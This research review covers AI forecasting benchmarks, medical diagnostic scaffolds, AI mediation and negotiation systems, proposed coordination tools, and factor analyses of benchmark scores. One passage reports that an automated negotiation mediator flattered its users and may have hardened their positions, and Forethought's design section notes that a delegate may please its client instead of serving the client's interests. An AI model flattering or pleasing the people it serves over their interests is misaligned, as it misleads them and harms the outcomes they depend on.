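The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which takes half its questions from prediction platforms and generates the other half from data series such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

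Cassi's system resembles the other forecasting scaffolds. It breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves current information and filters it for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce the final probability. On market questions, it was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median.

The Institute tested whether the superforecasters were more accurate than Cassi and got a p-value of 0.41, which is not good evidence that they were. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind were about 0.15, which is weaker support for parity. The Institute cautioned that the margins of error overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI victory. It also noted that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that its statistical method for bridging the gap since then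 becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticised the human baseline. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main points are sound. The superforecasters in the baseline mostly worked alone in July 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals. It also complains that some "market questions", such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are easy to answer from databases.

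To compare people and systems that answered different questions, the Institute subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's on market questions. In *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculates that the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 on the 57 of their market questions that have been settled, and that Cassi beat it by 0.0220 on its own questions. The difference between them is small, and 57 is a small sample.

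Published ForecastBench scores can also change without any change in the forecasts. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where higher is better. By August they trailed Cassi, 75.6 to 76.6. Their forecasts had not changed, and neither had their advantage over the market. Their score fell because ForecastBench recalculates its scale as new questions settle, and the newer questions were harder. Cassi did overtake them, but the 4.7-point drop in their score is not evidence that people got worse at forecasting.

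### Beating the price or repeating it

ForecastBench puts the market price of each market question in the prompt, so a model can score well by repeating that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

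Dominus describes this as failing to beat the price that forecasters were shown, which is a little unfair to them. ForecastBench scores entries against the price on the day their forecasts are due, but the prompt gives forecasters a price from ten days earlier. The newer price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 69 beat the estimated score for copying the older price, though some of those leads are probably luck.

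Cassi and the superforecasters do beat the newer price when tested alone (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus considers these tests fair because other people had singled out both weeks earlier. That argument holds for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human standard from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi, which the Institute singled out for its high score on largely the same questions. The evidence that any AI system beats the market on ForecastBench therefore rests on one entry, whose high score may have been luck.

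Plain models depend heavily on the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models, which lack the tools of the outside entries, both with and without that price. Dominus puts their typical score at 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 that a forecaster gets for always answering 50%. With it they score 68.1, still less than the 70.9 they would get by copying the price.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by a group that also builds forecasting systems, measures how much a forecast improves a prediction that already uses the market price. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, the models' forecasts improved the log score by about 0.001, which is equivalent to raising the probability given to the true outcome by about 0.1%. Newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters improved the score by about 0.09 in the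 one round for which their forecasts are public, equivalent to raising that probability by about 9%. The preprint mostly tests models rather than full systems. Outside entries that do their own research scored slightly higher than the models, but the group considers that result fragile.

Copying market prices cannot fully explain the results of systems that search well. AIA beat the market on the 76 ForecastBench market questions even when Alur and colleagues hid the price and blocked the main prediction-market sites, though this was a small backtest.

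Good Judgment points to a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market in the low 90s, and the AI at one point below 90%. One confident success is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but an AI that starts from the market price will have trouble noticing when the market is wrong.

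The Institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would settle the complaint about old data. By early December no results had appeared in the news. Good Judgment expects the same weakness if the superforecasters again work alone.

### What the builders did

Metaculus surveys the people who build bots for its tournaments. After the spring 2026 season, it correlated 33 features of the bots with their average peer scores, using up to 42 bots that had forecast at least 100 questions.

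| Feature | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 makes the final forecast | +0.42 |
| Bot checks similar questions or markets | +0.34 |
| Bot reads web pages directly (scraping) | +0.33 |
| Hours of development | +0.32 |
| Model calls per question | +0.20 |
| Number of research sources | +0.19 |
| Cost per question | +0.17 |
| Bot combines several forecasts | −0.19 |
| Bot pushes forecasts away from 50% | −0.30 |

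None of these is statistically significant after a correction for testing 33 features. Four, including development hours, passed the usual 5% threshold before the correction, but chance alone would produce one or two. So the survey cannot establish that longer development helps, and Liang's 150 hours show that it isn't always necessary. The answers are self-reported, and only prize winners were required to respond.

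Pushing forecasts away from 50% helped AIA but was correlated with lower scores on Metaculus, perhaps because some builders pushed too far for its logarithmic score. Checking markets was correlated with higher scores, which suggests that on Metaculus, too, good bots get some of their accuracy from other forecasters.

The evidence on research is a little more consistent. Metaculus reports in its *FutureEval* summary that prize winners used an average of about 1.7 distinct research sources, compared with 1.0 for the rest, and that no single search provider was consistently better. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, fits this pattern. Its builder says it runs several research services at once, takes screenshots of the pages that will settle a question, and combines several runs. Metaculus repeats this account but doesn't claim that it explains the win.

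Better evidence that scaffolds matter comes from Metaculus's own bots, which use little more than a standard prompt and a news search. At least one finished in the top ten in each of the five earlier tournaments Metaculus lists, and one came first in early 2025. In spring 2026 none made the top ten and only one made the top 20. Model choice may explain part of this drop, since Metaculus's best bot that season ran on GPT-5.1 while some rivals used GPT-5.4. After the autumn 2025 season, Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* concluded from 39 responses that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everybody uses a leading model. Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth around nine months of model progress.

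### Questions that nobody has tested well

A system that only matched superforecasters would still be useful. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. But the tests mostly cover yes-or-no questions whose answers are known within months, and governments often need other kinds of forecast. For example, a government deciding whether to sign a treaty wants to know what will happen if it signs and what will happen if it does not.

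A conditional question asks what would happen under each of two conditions, and it is hard to score because only one of them comes true. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with the Institute's staff. The staff expect gradual improvement and think AIs are still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already sell conditional forecasts, and the Institute is preparing a benchmark for such forecasts.

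Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell a policymaker what effect a choice would have. Suppose the economy is likely to be bad if the Democrats win the next election. That may be because a bad economy helps them win, in which case electing them does no harm. To isolate the effect of the election, a forecaster has to hold the other causes fixed. An AI could in principle do this by forecasting all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors, which is too many for any human team. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

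The Institute's staff are testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what it caused, which is impossible in real diplomacy. The experiment can show whether AIs are worse at causal questions than at ordinary ones in the game, but the researchers will have to assume that the gap is similar in the real world.

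People and AIs that forecast other subjects very well have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would advance. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, during the year. Some experts think these underestimates were one large correlated mistake that may not recur. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past, fails in a field that changes this quickly. Telling an AI to assume fast progress does not help much, because the AI then raises its estimates for every question about AI without working out the consequences.

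Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test because researchers have to wait for the answers. The Metaculus Cup covers questions about four months ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still have an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to check. Astral Codex Ten identifies one good study of 25-year forecasts, and it tested only people. The ideal experiment would ask an AI with no knowledge of recent decades to forecast them. Removing that knowledge completely would be difficult, and a single leaked fact could give away many answers.

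## Advisory systems for mediation, negotiation and treaty monitoring

A mediator between two armies needs advice on what to do, and a probability is only part of that advice. An advisory pipeline gathers material on a case, works on it with tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and gives a decision-maker a recommendation with reasons. It can use the same retrieval, ensembles and division of labour as a forecasting system.

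Advice is as hard to score as a conditional forecast, since we see the outcome of only one option. Medicine is a partial exception because doctors often learn what was wrong with the patient, so researchers can give the same cases to a system and its base model and count the correct diagnoses.

### A panel of doctors played by one model

Microsoft ran this comparison in 2025 for its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The player, a doctor or a program, reads two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies a finding only if the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the published case doesn't mention,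 this model invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Another model scores the diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. Each visit costs $300, plus the list prices of the tests.

MAI-DxO has a single model play five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after every finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best tell those diseases apart. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little. Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. In one version, a separate model call estimates the cost of each order, and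 the panel can then cancel the order.

With OpenAI's o3 as the base model, the results were these:

| Version | Correct | Cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels, with another panel choosing among their answers | 85.5% | $7,184 |

A single panel without a budget solved about ten more cases than o3 alone, which is not a statistically significant gain, but the ensemble's gain of 6.9 points is significant. Weaker models benefited more, and MAI-DxO added an average of 11 points across all the models Nori and colleagues tried.

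The panel's savings are more striking than its accuracy. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. Used alone, o3 identified an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, included a question to the patient about hand sanitizer, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. But the prompt for the plain models instructed them to order enough tests to reach a diagnosis and did not mention cost, so the comparison mixes the effect of the panel with the effect of an instruction to save money. One sentence about cost might have given o3 part of the same saving.

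### The comparison with doctors

Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* advertised a success rate more than four times that of experienced physicians. The 21 doctors in the study got 19.9% of their cases right, at an average cost of $2,963. Most of the advantage comes from the base model, since o3 alone scored almost four times as high as the doctors. GPT-4o alone got 49.3%, more than the best individual doctor (41%). The comparison with doctors is therefore very weak evidence of how much the orchestrator adds.

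The comparison is also unfair to the doctors. In *AI vs doctors*, a comment on a *BMJ* blog, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that the doctors could not consult textbooks or colleagues, that 21 generalists are too few to represent the profession, and that the journal picks its cases because they are unusual. They also pointed out that the work had not been peer reviewed.

Nori and colleagues concede much of this. They did not let the doctors use search engines because the cases are online, and they recruited only generalists, who in practice would refer many such patients to a specialist. They also note that none of the 304 patients was healthy, so the test could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people.

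### Other medical systems

An independent test of MAI-DxO was much less favourable. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GraphDx*, ran it with three other base models on 200 exam-style cases (MedQA) and 200 cases from real hospital records (MIMIC-IV), alongside their own system, GraphDx. These are the shares of cases that scored at least 8 out of 10:

| Cases and base model | Model alone | MAI-DxO | GraphDx |
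|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 75.0% | 88.7% |
| MedQA, Kimi-k2 | 66.8% | 64.0% | 93.2% |
| MedQA, Llama-3.3 | 65.7% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| MIMIC-IV, DeepSeek-V3 | 56.8% | 45.0% | 83.0% |
| MIMIC-IV, Kimi-k2 | 54.2% | 45.0% | 79.3% |
| MIMIC-IV, Llama-3.3 | 50.3% | 30.8% | 82.2% |

MAI-DxO beat the plain model in one row out of six and had higher test costs in five. Nori and colleagues found the largest gains with weaker models, but here Llama-3.3, which Tan and colleagues treat as the less capable model, lost the most. Their explanation is that a panel run entirely by prompts needs a model that follows complicated instructions well. Tan and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and both the patients and the marker were language models. The marker did agree with medical experts on success or failure in 94.8% of the cases they checked. Even so, the result suggests that a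 system gain measured with one model on one set of cases may not carry over to another model or set of cases.

GraphDx moves much of the reasoning out of the model. A language model first builds a map that links diseases to symptoms, and symptoms to the tests that can confirm them. During a case, ordinary code adds up the evidence for each disease and ranks the possible tests by how much they would reveal relative to their cost and invasiveness. Tan and colleagues removed these parts one at a time with Llama-3.3 on MedQA. The model alone succeeded in 65.7% of cases. It reached 71.5% with a map summary it made up itself, 77.5% with the real map but no scoring code, and 88.3% with both the real map and the scoring code.

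In the main test, the map usually already contained the right disease. On hospital cases whose diseases Tan and colleagues had left out of the map, GraphDx led DeepSeek-V3 alone by 1.0 point on the ten-point scale, compared with 1.7 in the main test.

Papers on two other medical systems report gains over plain models. In *EviDx* (2026), a scaffold that makes a model gather evidence before answering raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 18% to 44% on multiple-choice diagnosis. When small models had to name the disease without options, some scores stayed near zero, so the scaffold could not supply medical knowledge that the model lacked. On 525 cases from OpenAI's HealthBench Professional benchmark, *MDIA* (2026) reports a score of 0.617 for its pipeline running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.438 for the plain model. The developers ran their own system but took the plain model's score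 from OpenAI's paper, so differences in setup may account for some of the gap.

### The Habermas Machine

Coordination has no equivalent of the final diagnosis against which to check a system's advice. The best-known test of an AI mediator relied on the judgement of the people it mediated between. That test was of Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group can endorse and is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public debate. Its designers published their experiments in *Science* in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reviews the method and the results.

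Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, for example 32. A second, the reward model, predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts. A program then treats the predicted rankings as ballots and selects the top drafts using the Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head contests. The participants rank these drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system revises the statement in response, and the group votes again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

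The election uses rankings because scores encourage people to exaggerate. Suppose two people give draft A six points and draft B five, while a third gives A zero and B ten. B wins on points, 20 to 12, but A wins on rankings because two of the three prefer it. Tessler and colleagues note that organisers can also use the choice of voting rule to decide openly how much weight a minority should have.

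The experiments took place in 2023 with 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). More than 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, a figure that *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) repeats. The machine needed seconds for a task that took the human mediators several minutes. Groups were less divided afterwards. The machine's first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but its drafts after the round of criticism gave minority opinions more than proportional weight.

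The system's modest lead over human mediators does not show a system gain, because a plain language model might have done the same. DeepMind also tested the system's components and found that the simulated election contributed most to participants' endorsement of the statements. This is some of the better evidence that the design of a coordination system matters. As with Halawi and colleagues' forecaster, however, the scaffold cannot explain the whole result, because DeepMind had trained both models further on participants' votes and ratings. The underlying model, Chinchilla, dates from 2022.

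Tessler and colleagues think that prompted chatbots could also run the procedure, with some drawbacks. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested the procedure with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. It used an automatic score for how well a statement fits the participants' opinions, emphasizing the participant it fits worst, where lower is better. The procedure scored 15.54 with one draft, when there is no choice to vote on, and 15.55 with fifty. A simpler procedure, which generates several drafts and keeps the best, did better at every number of drafts. No people voted in this test, so it does not overturn the 2024 finding. But a small model that has never trained on people's votes may predict them poorly, which would make the election unreliable.

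Critics have since questioned whether these systems should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports the scholar Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion steered towards consensus, so a machine that optimises for agreement may work against the kind of debate he valued.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the effort the procedure requires. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions but people still have to read, write and come back, so it has AI representatives deliberate for them. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) had studied similar representatives in a consensus procedure with groups of three to five.

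### Peacebuilders and roommates

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports on a related method used during a war in 2024. The researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace and more than 100 civil-society peacebuilders, who were Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group held its own round of dialogue from April, and a joint round followed.

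In each round, participants answered questions online and voted on a sample of one another's answers, and a program estimated the votes they had not cast. The system then ranked the answers in two ways. The first scores each answer by its support in the group that likes it least, so an answer with 70% support on one side and 65% on the other ranks above one with 95% and 40%. This counts every group equally, however many of its members took part, which mattered because the organisers expected unequal numbers. The second uses the algorithm behind Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that displays a correction only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

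A GPT-4 model merged the best answers into clear statements, keeping the participants' own wording where it could. Human experts reviewed the statements, and the participants voted on them. This produced five statements to world leaders and five to people in the region, each with at least 84% support on every side.

Selection explains part of that figure, because the process discards answers that one side dislikes and the participants had already chosen to work for peace. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study and say they had few opportunities for controlled comparison, so the language model's own contribution is unknown. A human editor could have merged the answers, and the voting and ranking would have worked without a language model.

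Other tools help with the material mediators work from. *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (2026) describes text classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories, built with peacebuilders to find divisive content online. It notes that most software for this purpose serves marketing departments, and that people in a conflict change their coded language to avoid detection. In online dispute resolution, according to *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025), AI analyses the outcomes of similar past cases and drafts joint agreements.

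*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) tests a negotiation support system in a small controlled experiment. Ideally, a mediator talks to each party alone before the parties meet, but many skip this step. The paper cites a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34% left out substantive preparation in civil cases and 61% did in family cases. The system holds these private conversations using four modules, all running on GPT-4o. The first estimates the person's priorities and mood from the conversation, the second conducts the conversation, the third approves or rejects each reply before the person sees it, and the fourth writes a report for the human mediator.

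In the first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, noise and guests. Twenty talked to the system for about ten minutes and 18 to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 with the system and from 3.09 to 3.73 with a person, on a five-point scale. The system estimated what participants wanted more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professional mediator.

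It also flattered its users. About 37% of its messages contained affirmation, twice the human rate. Its users ended up caring slightly more about the disputed issues, while people who had talked to a human cared less. Hardening clients' positions is harmful in a mediator, but the groups were small and the difference may be chance. In a second study, new instructions to challenge vague answers brought the affirmation rate down to 16.8%, close to the human level.

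Both studies compared the system with people. Bergen and Kraus take the accurate guesses as support for a separate prediction module, but a single GPT-4o prompt might guess equally well. The students never negotiated, so the experiment measured how prepared they felt, not whether they would have reached better agreements.

### How this compares with forecasting

There is far less evidence of system gain here than in forecasting. Alur and colleagues scored AIA Forecaster and its base model on the same 498 questions, then scored each stage separately. The coordination systems above have had no comparable tests, apart from experiments that removed parts of the Habermas Machine. They are usually compared with a human mediator, which helps someone choosing between the two but does not isolate the value of the scaffold.

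Some studies test plain models as mediators, but they compare the models with one another. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) had three chat models draft proposals for groups. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) had models judge hostile arguments from Reddit and write calming replies, and found that commercial models did better than open ones. The choice of base model evidently matters in mediation, but these comparisons don't show whether a scaffold adds anything to a good one. Testing that in Bergen and Kraus's experiment would take only a third group of students and one carefully written prompt.

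### AI forecasters as advisers

Some AI advice is already in use, most of it from forecasting companies. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, publishes AI forecasts on its website next to those of experts. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives probabilities from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, with each system's reasons. Questions stay on the page after they resolve, so readers will be able to see which forecasts were right.

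The comparison between Mantic, the experts and the Metaculus crowd won't be on equal terms. Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, the experts finished on 27 July, and the Metaculus figures date from 11 August, so the Metaculus crowd had eight more weeks of news than Mantic. The experts also answered only six of the questions.

Governments have also bought such advice, but little about it is public. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, an AFP report, says that Mantic "has also worked for the British government" but gives no details of the work or its results. Mantic also supplies a large American company with scenarios for future regulation in its industry. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky told AFP that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy, because they can act on a forecast immediately if they expect to profit. A ministry has no comparable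 way to tell whether the advice was worth the money.

### Forethought's designs

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a fuller set of possible tools. It lists six designs, starting with those Forethought considers most achievable, and two more that would support the rest. The "defense-favoured" qualification is there because the same tools could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup, and Forethought wants to speed up only the versions that seem likely to do more good than harm.

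| Design | What it would do | How far along, on Forethought's account |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interview 3 to 300 people separately, propose a decision and revise it after complaints | Early versions exist, including the Habermas Machine and a service called Chord |
| Automated negotiation | Let an AI delegate for each side bargain through a neutral mediator program | Sketch; low-stakes trials are possible now |
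| Arbitration | Rule on contract disputes, with appeal to people | Sketch; models can do basic versions of most steps |
| Background networking | Find people who would gain from dealing with one another | Sketch; technically within reach, but privacy is a hard problem |
| Structured transparency | Check an institution's public claims against its internal records | Sketch; the analysis is feasible, but access to records may need new laws |
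| Confidential monitoring | Inspect one party's secret data and tell the other whether it is keeping a deal | Sketch; technically difficult |
| AI delegates | Represent a person in any of the above | Sketch; suggests starting with better ways to ask people what they want |
| Charter tech | Predict how the rules of a constitution or charter will work and how people might abuse them | Sketch |

*Habermolt* is a working example of a delegate, at least for group discussion. The rest of the list includes both technical problems and problems that better models may not solve.

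In a negotiation, Forethought's neutral mediator would hear both sides' private limits and look for a deal. Suppose a seller would accept anything over $50, a buyer would pay up to $60, and the mediator splits the difference at $55. The seller can raise the price to $59 by claiming a limit of $58. But if the buyer also bluffs and claims a limit of $52, the mediator finds no overlap, and a deal that both wanted falls through. Forethought acknowledges that, by known impossibility theorems, no mediator can always remove the incentive to misstate one's position without giving up many good deals. It hopes for designs in which lying rarely helps or is hard to do well. It also worries that current systems are not secure enough for high stakes, and that a delegate may please its client instead of serving the client's interests, as Bergen and Kraus's flattering mediator did.

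Forethought's design for monitoring is meant to let organisation A prove something to organisation B without opening its files. The two agree on an AI auditor and a list of questions. The auditor reads A's data, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and sends both sides a report on its conclusions, how complete its access was, and whether anyone tried to mislead it. It then deletes the data. A more ambitious version would run on hardware that both sides can check, so neither has to trust the company that runs the auditor. Forethought's earlier list of tools also included AI arms inspectors that could be trusted to keep secrets. Forethought warned there that tools for binding parties to their commitments could be used for extortion or to lock in a bad choice.

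Forethought suggests legal, financial and supply-chain audits as first applications, which are a long way from arms control. Its proposed first prototype would try to tell whether the environment it is inspecting is real or counterfeit. An inspected state controls much of what inspectors see, so this is the same problem as Zhang and Stadie's fake article, except that the state could forge the whole record instead of one article.

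A monitoring tool also needs a different test from the medical ones, because most sites under a working treaty comply with it, whereas every patient in Microsoft's cases was ill. Suppose a tool compares satellite images with a government's declarations, catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites. If one site in a hundred is in violation, only about 15% of its alarms will be real, and each false one may start a diplomatic quarrel. A tool could therefore score very well on a set of known violations and still be useless to inspectors. A fair test would consist mostly of compliant sites, include some forged evidence, and give the same files to the base model for comparison.

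## The correlation between AI abilities, and what a system can change about it

A model that reads satellite photographs well enough to help treaty inspectors will probably be good at other things too, including some that the inspectors would not want anyone to be able to do. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest, so there seems to be little room to choose which abilities arrive first. But the studies behind this observation mostly compare models without task-specific scaffolds, and such a scaffold may change the order.

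### One factor from many benchmarks

Psychologists found the same pattern in people long ago. Pupils who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman gave the name g to whatever the tests have in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that "general intelligence" in this tradition refers to the correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. Krakauer applies Spearman's idea to 39 AI models from 2019 to 2025, using 14 benchmarks in place of the mental tests.

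The usual method is principal component analysis. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely scattered scores would not dominate. Then they found the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its general capability score. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model for its time, scored 4.85, and the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

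The share of variance that this component explains follows closely from the correlations between benchmarks. If two benchmarks have a correlation of r, the best sum weights them equally and has a variance of 1 + r, out of a total of 2. With b benchmarks that all have correlation r with one another, the share is r + (1 − r)/b, the same expression as for averaging forecasts with correlated errors. Ren and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.675 between benchmarks on 26 chat models. The formula then gives a share of 70%, and they measured 70.8%. On 27 models without the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, the measured share was 78.3%.

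So finding that one factor explains 71% of the differences is nearly the same as finding that the average correlation is about 0.68. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure much the same thing.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, got a lower figure in 2025. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variance. The analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled gaps in the table with estimates from the five most similar models. The twelve benchmarks that made up 80% of the total weight all had positive and fairly even weights, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics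 problems, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam.

This is hard to reconcile with another Epoch AI result. Across a set of benchmarks with enough models in common, the median correlation between models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks was 0.73 (0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields). By the formula above, that should correspond to a first component that explains about three quarters of the variance.

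The likely reason is that the models vary so widely. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test, so a benchmark that covers everything from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) will correlate strongly with others like it. Restricting the table to newer benchmarks removes some of that variation. Ren and colleagues' models also differed enormously in size. So general capability probably predicts less among the leading models of a single year than the 71% suggests.

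Small tables add further uncertainty. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested 18 models on agent-safety benchmarks and two capability measures, and found that the first component explained 48.7% of the variance. That figure ranged from 38.4% to 52.7% when the researchers left out parts of the table. It fell to 40.8% when they used ranks instead of scores, and a standard check against random data then showed no common factor. One safety measure, from the AgentHarm benchmark, also pointed the opposite way from the capability measures. The researchers declined to conclude that a general "safety factor" exists.

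Studies disagree even on the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found one. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that leave out many relevant abilities.

### The second component

After the first component, Epoch AI looked for the weighted sum of scores that best explains the remaining variation. Being good at operating a computer, doing simulated office work and playing the factory-building game *Factorio* raised a model's value on this second component, while being good at video questions or very hard mathematics lowered it. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant when compared with random tables of the same shape.

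Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for why the first component dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers invest in all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark tables would look about the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

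If the correlation between abilities is contingent, a developer could change the order in which abilities arrive by training for some of them first. The differences produced so far seem modest. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude's advantage in software has lasted through most generations, but in mathematics Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level. One point is small on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

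These figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index and its versions for single fields. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace, so the field indexes cannot show whether hacking is improving faster than mathematics. The general index also contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 in a separate calculation to cover that field.

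### Adding a scaffold to the equation

A simple equation separates what a model contributes from what a scaffold contributes. For a task in domain d:

score = a + b·g + s + e

Here g is the model's general capability, a is the starting level, and b is how much performance in domain d improves with each point of g. The term s is the gain from a scaffold built for d, and e is everything else, including luck.

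Suppose a researcher gives 30 models the same bare prompt and finds a correlation of 0.9 between their scores and g. If she then puts all 30 into a scaffold that adds 20 points to each score, the correlation is still exactly 0.9, and it would be the same if the scaffold added 2 points or 200. When every model has the same scaffold, s is a constant and cannot be separated from a in the data. A strong correlation between abilities is therefore no evidence that scaffolds can add only a little. Measuring s requires running the same model with and without the scaffold, as Alur and colleagues did with AIA Forecaster.

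The equation also helps avoid crediting a scaffold with its model's progress. Ren and colleagues found that MT-Bench, which scores how well a chatbot's answers suit human preferences, correlated 0.79 with general capability, so a company could present a larger model as progress on safety. They called this "safetywashing". Similarly, if a mediation service improves only because its supplier released a better model, its mediation ability has not moved ahead of other AI abilities.

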